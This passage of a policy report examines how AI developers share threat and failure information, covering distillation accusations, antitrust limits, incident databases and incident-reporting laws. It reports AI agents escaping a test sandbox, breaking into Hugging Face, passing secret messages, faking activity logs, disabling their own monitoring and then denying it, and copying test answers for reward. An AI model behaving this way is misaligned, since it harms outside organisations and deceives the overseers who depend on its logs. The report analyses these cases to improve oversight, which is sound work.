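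Just Security describes all three accounts as revealing a pattern of industrial-scale copying by Chinese labs. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that argues for government intervention, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both identified the Chinese developer DeepSeek as responsible for such attacks.

That is some corroboration, because each company could examine its own records. But the two companies that name DeepSeek may not have seen the same accounts, or even the same campaign, since a lab can copy from each of them separately. They also compete with DeepSeek, which gives them an interest in the accusation. In his testimony, Meserole says only that DeepSeek has been accused of adversarial distillation. The Forum's brief doesn't name any company as a copier.

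In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, cites the report in comments to regulators and adds that the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

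Meserole later described more limited cooperation to Congress, in remarks that Just Security quotes. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". His account and Bloomberg's report could both be accurate if members help each other recognise copying but each decides alone how to respond.

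A Just Security article goes further and says American companies aren't collaborating to stop distillation. Its authors have a stake in that claim, because they developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of a bill that would make such collaboration easier.

These accounts don't show whether the companies have found any copiers by sharing information. Copying remained a concern after the exchange began. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

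### What competition law might forbid

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between competitors. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

For AI developers, the risk depends on what they do with the information. Suppose two of them suspect the same customer of copying their models:

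1. One tells the other which networks the suspicious requests come from. This is probably lawful if the companies stick to security information.
2. They agree that both will refuse to serve the customer. This could look like a boycott.
3. They agree to delay their next models so that the customer has nothing new to copy. This could look like an agreement to restrict output, which a court might treat as illegal in itself.

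Just Security accepts that existing law presumably allows some sharing of information on AI security, but argues that the main problem is uncertainty. Whether sharing is legal depends on the details of each case, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask the company's lawyers for permission. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, can give an opinion in advance, but often take months.

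The two agencies made the law less clear in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They have since asked for comments on a replacement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* acknowledges that the withdrawal left companies without guidance and lists information sharing among the possible topics.

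Cybersecurity companies once had similar worries about competition law. In April 2014, federal agencies said that it shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. But their statement couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, and the 2015 information-sharing Act later added an explicit exemption. According to Just Security, the Act doesn't cover the newer AI risks. For example, copying a model by asking it questions isn't clearly an attack on a computer.

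On July 23, 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced a bill to fill this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information or help each other with six kinds of risk. These include copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, help with making weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Because it includes loss of control, the bill would cover some failure reports as well as misuse intelligence.

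The bill would also let companies coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model, which is much more controversial than sharing a warning about an attacker. To use the protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office adds that companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and that price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. Google is among the bill's supporters.

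Some of the opposition to antitrust exemptions is about agreements to slow AI development rather than threat intelligence sharing. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition experts a similar question about coordinated slowdowns for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition.

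Most of the evidence that competition law prevents sharing comes from the companies, their association and people who want the law changed. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. It also concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. An outsider can't easily tell these reasons apart, because a company that doesn't want to help a rival can also cite legal advice.

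### Personal data and secrets

The information that would best identify an attacker is often personal. An account may contain a name, an email address, payment details and months of conversations, some of them about other people. European data protection law generally requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing such data with another. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can provide one, but the company may share only what is necessary. If it wrongly suspects a customer, it gives a competitor information about an innocent person.

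The Forum says its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its public descriptions of the agreement don't mention privacy law, so we can't tell from them whether members exchange details of individual accounts or what they remove before sharing.

Trade secrets are a particular problem when direct competitors exchange information. A report on a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do. A report on distillation may reveal how the developer monitors its customers, and a detailed jailbreak report may show how its safeguards work. The Forum's limits on the use of shared information are supposed to make such disclosures safer, but an engineer who has learned how a rival's safeguards work will still know this when working on a product.

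Information about a weakness can also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that experts review all its publications on AI and cyber threats because they could create security risks. The Forum has proposed dividing the results of tests of what models can do in biology into three groups: results for the public, results for trusted networks of experts, and results that a company should keep to itself. It also hopes to give other organisations some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

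Members have legal concerns about governments too. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can oblige them to report incidents to an authority. Meserole asks for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under export controls, and on when the public could obtain information that a company has voluntarily given to the government.

### Why they share anyway

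Developers still have practical reasons to share. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, so a warning can let a competitor learn about it before an attack. The company that sends the warning may later receive a useful one in return.

The companies also share a commercial interest in stopping distillation, because a copier can use their models to build a rival product. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He didn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the foreign labs' own research.

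If several developers have models of similar ability, a copier needs access to only one of them. A developer therefore can't solve the problem of copying by improving only its own defences, because it depends partly on how well its competitors detect copying.

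## Public databases of AI incidents

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no figures on its exchange, but anyone can inspect the public databases of AI incidents. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review them. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Sean McGregor started AIID in the hope that incident reports would make AI safer, as they had made flying safer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to process news reports. Both databases cover misuse as well as failures and depend mainly on news reports.

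### One scam in two databases

A scammer in Taiwan sent an 81-year-old man AI-generated photographs and asked him for money for a funeral. Bank staff and the police recognised the pictures as fakes and intervened before he lost any money. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the case as an AI incident, dated December 5, 2026.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how such an entry comes about:

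1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's software takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could) or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article separately. If the articles' most common label differs from the group's, the group takes the articles' label.
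4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

None of these steps involves a human editor. The Taiwanese case should probably have been classified as a hazard, because the bank prevented the harm. The model's published explanation includes this point, but the model still classified the case as an incident because AI was central to the attempt.

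A case can enter the AI Incident Database (AIID) only if somebody submits it. Under the procedure in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the contributor supplies an article's text, web address, author and dates. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor writes a description of about 500 characters and names the developer, deployer, people harmed and AI system. The editor also considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI.

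AIID accepts near harm if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. The guide's example is a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer, so the Taiwanese case would qualify. But if an AI agent's built-in permission check stops it from deleting customer records, the event usually doesn't count, although other developers might learn a lot from it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

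### Many entries, fewer events

AIID's editors treat articles as evidence about an event, so they add a later lawsuit or investigation to the existing incident record. AIM often creates a new entry instead. On December 4, 2026, it listed the European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as a new entry, although they concerned earlier hacks by the companies' AI agents. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Duplicates also occur within those four days. On December 4, AIM listed the same fall in the price of bitcoin twice, under different titles.

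Eleven of AIM's 17 newest entries at the time were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Three of the other six, which were listed as incidents, described a trend or new regulations instead of a specific event. The sample is tiny, but it suggests caution about AIM's total of roughly 19,660 incidents and hazards. The OECD calls AIM a "media discourse monitor".

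In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested both databases by looking for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to pick out the matching entries, then inspected them.

| | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
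| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The other entries were duplicates, safety tests or articles about the problem in general. AIM's matches rose almost tenfold in a year, while the individual cases behind them rose from one to three. AIID had twice as many individual cases as AIM in 2025, although it was about a tenth of AIM's size. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had to filter AIM's entries on its website before downloading them.

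### Overlap and coverage

Nobody seems to have published the overlap between AIID and AIM as Li and colleagues did for threat feeds. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues came closest in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They pooled the two databases with AIAAIC, another human-edited collection, and merged records of the same event, leaving 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 appeared in AIID or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 (68%) appeared only in AIM.

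That isn't AIM's exclusive share, because the study doesn't report how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. The 68% is probably too high as well. The language model that grouped the records was told to keep them separate when unsure, and the main search for matches covered only records dated within 45 days of each other. AIM dates an entry by the news report and AIID normally by the event, so a harm that took two months to reach the news could easily count as two incidents.

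Researchers could measure the overlap directly by drawing 200 incidents at random from each database and searching for each one by hand in the other. They would need to report the percentage found for each sample, because the databases differ so much in size.

Researchers could also use the overlap to estimate the total number of incidents, as in the fish-counting example, but both databases draw on much the same news. A famous incident will probably be in both, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An incident that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering either, so the estimate leaves it out.

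Measuring coverage therefore requires a list of incidents from a source other than the news, like the list of scanners the telescope provided. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using official crash filings for vehicles, but no such list exists for most other AI harms.

### Delay

AIM is quick once a story appears, processing events that are one to four days old. AIID can be much slower. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 incidents that AIID editors added from February to April 2026. Nine of the first 25 happened in 2024 or 2025, and a later entry concerns an operation in 2022.

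Allmendinger and colleagues looked at incidents for which they knew both the date on the database record and the date the harm began. The median record was dated 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter were dated more than 485 days after. These dates don't show when the entries went online.

Measuring latency as Li and colleagues defined it would require the date each incident entered each database. Researchers could work out these dates for AIID from the snapshots it publishes. AIM is harder to study because its website allows downloads of only 100 results at a time. There doesn't appear to be any published comparison of how quickly the two databases add incidents.

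### Agreement between classifiers

People may classify the same incident differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreements but didn't eliminate them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, which may be because news reports describe the victim in more detail than the software.

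Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to classify AI incidents and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the main model and a human was 0.92 on 100 incidents. Between the main model and a smaller model from the same company, it was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the AI system.

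Deployers are hard to identify partly because definitions of "deployer" differ. In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta.

Coders can agree closely on how to read a record that is itself wrong. OECD's description of its method gives no error rate for AIM's classifier, and I know of no study that compares the labels for the same events in AIID and AIM.

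### Why counts can rise without more harm

A harm enters these databases only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI and publishes it, and a contributor or a news service then picks it up. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a series of filters whose effects multiply. In an invented example, AI causes 1,000 harms in a year. People notice half of them, attribute half of those to AI, and publish 40% of the remainder:

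1,000 × 50% × 50% × 40% = 100 recorded incidents

If journalists become more interested and report 60% of the harms the next year, the database gains 150 incidents. The count rises by 50% even though the number of harms is the same.

Booth (2026) reports that the number of incidents in AIID rose by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the previous year's total by October. Some of that growth is surely real, because far more people now use AI. But the count alone doesn't show how much of the growth comes from greater attention, wider use, or more dangerous systems.

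Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the last two for chatbots and self-harm. They extended OpenAI's published figures to other companies and estimated that American users' conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the proportion of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, even as the number of database entries rose sharply. These estimates are rough, and the researchers gave only a 59% probability that the risk per conversation had fallen while use grew.

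According to AIM's website, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but more product announcements would lower that share even if AI had become no safer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents will get less coverage as AI becomes routine. For example, a lawyer citing an invented case is less newsworthy after many others have done the same. The paper also suggests that this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of greater public interest.

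The count also depends on the efforts of volunteers and editors. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had made 84% of AIID's 5,866 submissions. From February to April, Atherton searched Balkan and other southeastern European media for incidents that AIID had missed. The largest category in that period was scams with fake images, video or audio, and 9 of its 22 incidents came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Given that search, the nine incidents are not good evidence of a sudden wave of fraud in the Balkans.

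Some harms rarely make the news. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

Incident data and expert opinion can also rank risks very differently. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared them for 20 security risks of software built on language models, and measured their agreement at a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks the model, first, but it came 12th in the incident data. Misinformation came 13th among the experts and second in the incident data. The experts may be wrong, or the incident data may undercount prompt injections, since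 victims may never discover them, whereas anyone can notice a false answer. Three of the 20 risks couldn't be measured from incidents.

Companies seldom fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that file reports with the US securities regulator had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents involving them. Of the 3,828 misuse cases in the pooled data, 45% named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI. A developer can't tell from such an entry whether its own model was involved.

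### Shared reporting formats

In one of the new AIID incidents, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS while working on a test version. This closely resembles the invented failure report about an agent that deletes customer records. AIID's submission form mostly collects details about the article, and the journalist may not have known the model version or the agent's permissions.

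A standard form for people with direct knowledge could collect more. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including a description of the incident. Countries can adapt their responses to their own laws.

The OECD already uses parts of the framework in AIM, but a language model fills in the fields from news articles and can't supply facts that the articles leave out. The OECD also plans to accept reports in this format directly from the public, though its description of AIM still lists that process as under development. There seems to be no public count of organisations that have adopted the framework.

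MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, launched a separate exchange in 2024 for security incidents involving AI. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. SecurityWeek reports that the exchange uses STIX, and that MITRE considers organisations for the trusted group after they submit an incident. This gives organisations a reason to contribute that AIS does not offer.

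Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew (2024) that the form deliberately has few required fields, to make reporting easier. That may bring in more reports, but the public STIX data suggests many contributors will skip the optional fields. Anonymity has the same drawback for recipients here as in AIS.

Sixteen organisations supported the project in its first year. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) presented it as a way to share news of vulnerabilities quickly, and Sundar (2025) announced a second year of work on emerging incidents. MITRE doesn't appear to have published how many incidents it has received or how many organisations submitted them, so outsiders can't tell how much the exchange is used.

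## Reporting AI failures to governments

Public databases mostly contain what journalists find out, and journalists rarely see an AI agent's logs. Developers have the logs, and several governments now require developers to report their worst failures. The American laws have produced little so far. Their thresholds are so high that no known case of an agent escaping its developer's control has clearly met them, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

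### Who has to report what

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. They must report any "critical safety incident". According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
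2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

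An agent mistakenly deleting a company's customer records would almost never meet this definition. The second category can include misuse, such as terrorists getting expert help with a biological weapon from a chatbot and then using the weapon.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four categories in almost the same words. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

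The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents". It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these providers, but those that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

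| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved |
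| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both states also require developers to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

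When the deadlines in the table start matters as much as how long they are. A developer in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation is complete. That argument is harder to make in New York because, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. None of these deadlines limits how long a developer may take to notice an incident.

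The reports can be very short. The two states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't specifically ask for the model version, the agent's permissions or how anyone noticed the problem.

Other developers won't normally receive the reports. California's office may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. Everyone else gets an annual anonymised, aggregated summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's first summary may be empty. The local news site Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

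### Federal guidance without a federal duty

No federal law clearly requires American developers to report AI failures, but the government built several voluntary channels in 2026. In July, the White House announced a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group's members share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems and try not to duplicate each other's work. The group can help fix a flaw that a developer's model finds in hospital software, but it isn't a channel for reporting that the model itself misbehaved.

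The US government took up AI misbehaviour in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

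The next day, three agencies published guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also defines two kinds of event:

- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.
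- A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The hypothetical agent that deleted customer records on a live server would have caused a control incident, even if the company had restored the records within a minute. If the server had rejected the password the agent found, the event would probably have been a near miss. If the agent had acted on instructions an attacker hid in a file, the attack would be the primary cause, so the event wouldn't count as a control incident.

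The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction by leaving out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

The guidance sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, and it includes events during development and testing. It therefore covers many events, whereas the state laws cover very few, but only the state laws are binding. What gets reported under the guidance also depends on how companies interpret "significant". The agencies ask each company to set up its own severity scores and leave a common approach for future work, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

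Developers also have no settled way to share what they learn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

### A breach below California's threshold

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke out of the test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. Mission Local reports that around 1,200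 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research group, agrees that three of the law's four categories don't apply, but thinks the fourth might.

The fourth category has three parts, and the breach fits the first two fairly well. The nonprofit METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, and Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Hugging Face Breach*, a law firm's article, stresses that the test wasn't meant to measure whether the models would attack an outside company. Someone could still argue that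 the test was bound to elicit this sort of behaviour because it asked the models to hack with their usual safety restrictions reduced.

The third part is the hardest to satisfy. A break-in for test answers would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Agents that can break in to pass a test could perhaps do something much worse for another goal, but the law doesn't specify how large the increase in risk must be or how to measure it.

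Snow gave his answer about two weeks before the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings, including the evidence of faked logs. The hearing's background paper had also left out the fourth category, describing the law as covering only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. The office doesn't seem to have changed its position since. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

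The breach would clearly have been a control incident under the federal guidance, which didn't exist at the time. In Europe, OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta note that it may not have had to. The breach caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may have been informal, because Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

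### How long detection and notification took

According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on July 21, the week after the first reports of the break-in. That timing would have met California's 15-day deadline, if that had applied, but might have missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

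But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had seen irregular activity as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. One agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task. Some of these events might well have counted as near misses or even control incidents under the later guidance, and reporting them could have warned other developers before the attack on Hugging Face.

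The delay was much longer in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't find out until September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI must therefore have discovered the breach around August, about two months after it happened.

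OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In the third case, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it took roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic detected it.

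| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | A few days, by Hugging Face | About a week at most, from when OpenAI learned of it to its public statement |
| Medicare, June | About two months | About a month |
| Philadelphia police, July | Two to three months | One to two weeks |

Legal deadlines apply only to the last column. Under a 72-hour rule, the Australian government would have heard nearly a month sooner, but still about two months late. In Philadelphia, the rule would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week. To shorten the rest of the delay, developers would have to monitor their agents better or search their logs sooner.

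The state laws wouldn't necessarily have helped the victims even if these events had met the threshold. They require a developer to tell a state office, and a report to California officials doesn't warn the Australian government or the Philadelphia police. The federal guidance treats coordinating with affected parties as a separate practice. It also asks developers to give outsiders a way to contact them about incidents, which would help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did.

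Victims may have reporting duties of their own. Under British and EU data protection law, a reportable breach of personal data remains reportable even if no human carried out the attack, as HSF Kramer explains. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the known attacks by agents didn't expose personal data. A 2022 American law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Even when victims report, they can usually describe only the break-in. The developer has the records showing which agent did it and what the agent was trying to do.

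### More cases after companies checked their logs

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. It found that on three occasions Claude models had reached the open internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Anthropic published these findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

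This is good evidence that one developer's failure report can help another. Once Anthropic knew this kind of failure was possible, it could look for the same thing in its own records, without needing an address to block or a file hash to search for. The warning wasn't issued under a reporting law, and a confidential report to California might never have reached Anthropic.

OpenAI has since published many more cases in which its agents misbehaved. By October 16, it had described 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents may have behaved unusually badly in those two months, or the cluster may reflect which logs the company searched. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many agents ran each month and how thoroughly OpenAI checked their activity.

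On October 20, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are hard to classify even under the broader federal definition, which requires an uninstructed action. The agents had instructions, but presumably nobody meant those instructions to cover the monitoring.

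When disclosure is voluntary, the company also chooses what to say and when. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity at OpenAI, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is therefore much more informative about the agents than about the company's own mistakes.

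### Widening the duty to report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank, argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that such events are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety at other companies. It makes seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | How it relates to the events of 2026 |
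|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Could have covered some of the warning signs OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | The public learned who had attacked Hugging Face only when OpenAI disclosed it |
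| Specify what data developers must keep | Detection took months in Australia and Philadelphia, so old logs mattered |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies may fear that their reports will be used against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic learned of OpenAI's failure from a public statement |

The second recommendation would change less than it seems to. The California and New York laws and their forms already cover internal use. The laws exclude events that occur in testing only in the fourth category, and only if the developer designed the test to elicit deception. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold mainly because it didn't cause enough harm, so extending the law to testing without lowering that threshold would have made little difference.

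Including near misses would matter more, but the term would need a careful definition. A developer may run huge numbers of agent tasks a day, and an agent that tries a forbidden command and gets an error message has arguably had a near miss. If developers reported every such attempt, officials could start ignoring the reports, like the analysts who ignored a trusted source because it sent too many emails. A law could require prompt reports only for serious near misses, such as an agent getting through one of several barriers, and periodic counts for the rest.

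Of the seven requirements, only the sharing requirement would directly turn reports to governments into an exchange between developers. EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry either, according to GovAI. Even a perfect report to the AI Office can therefore leave every other company uninformed.

### Candour and liability

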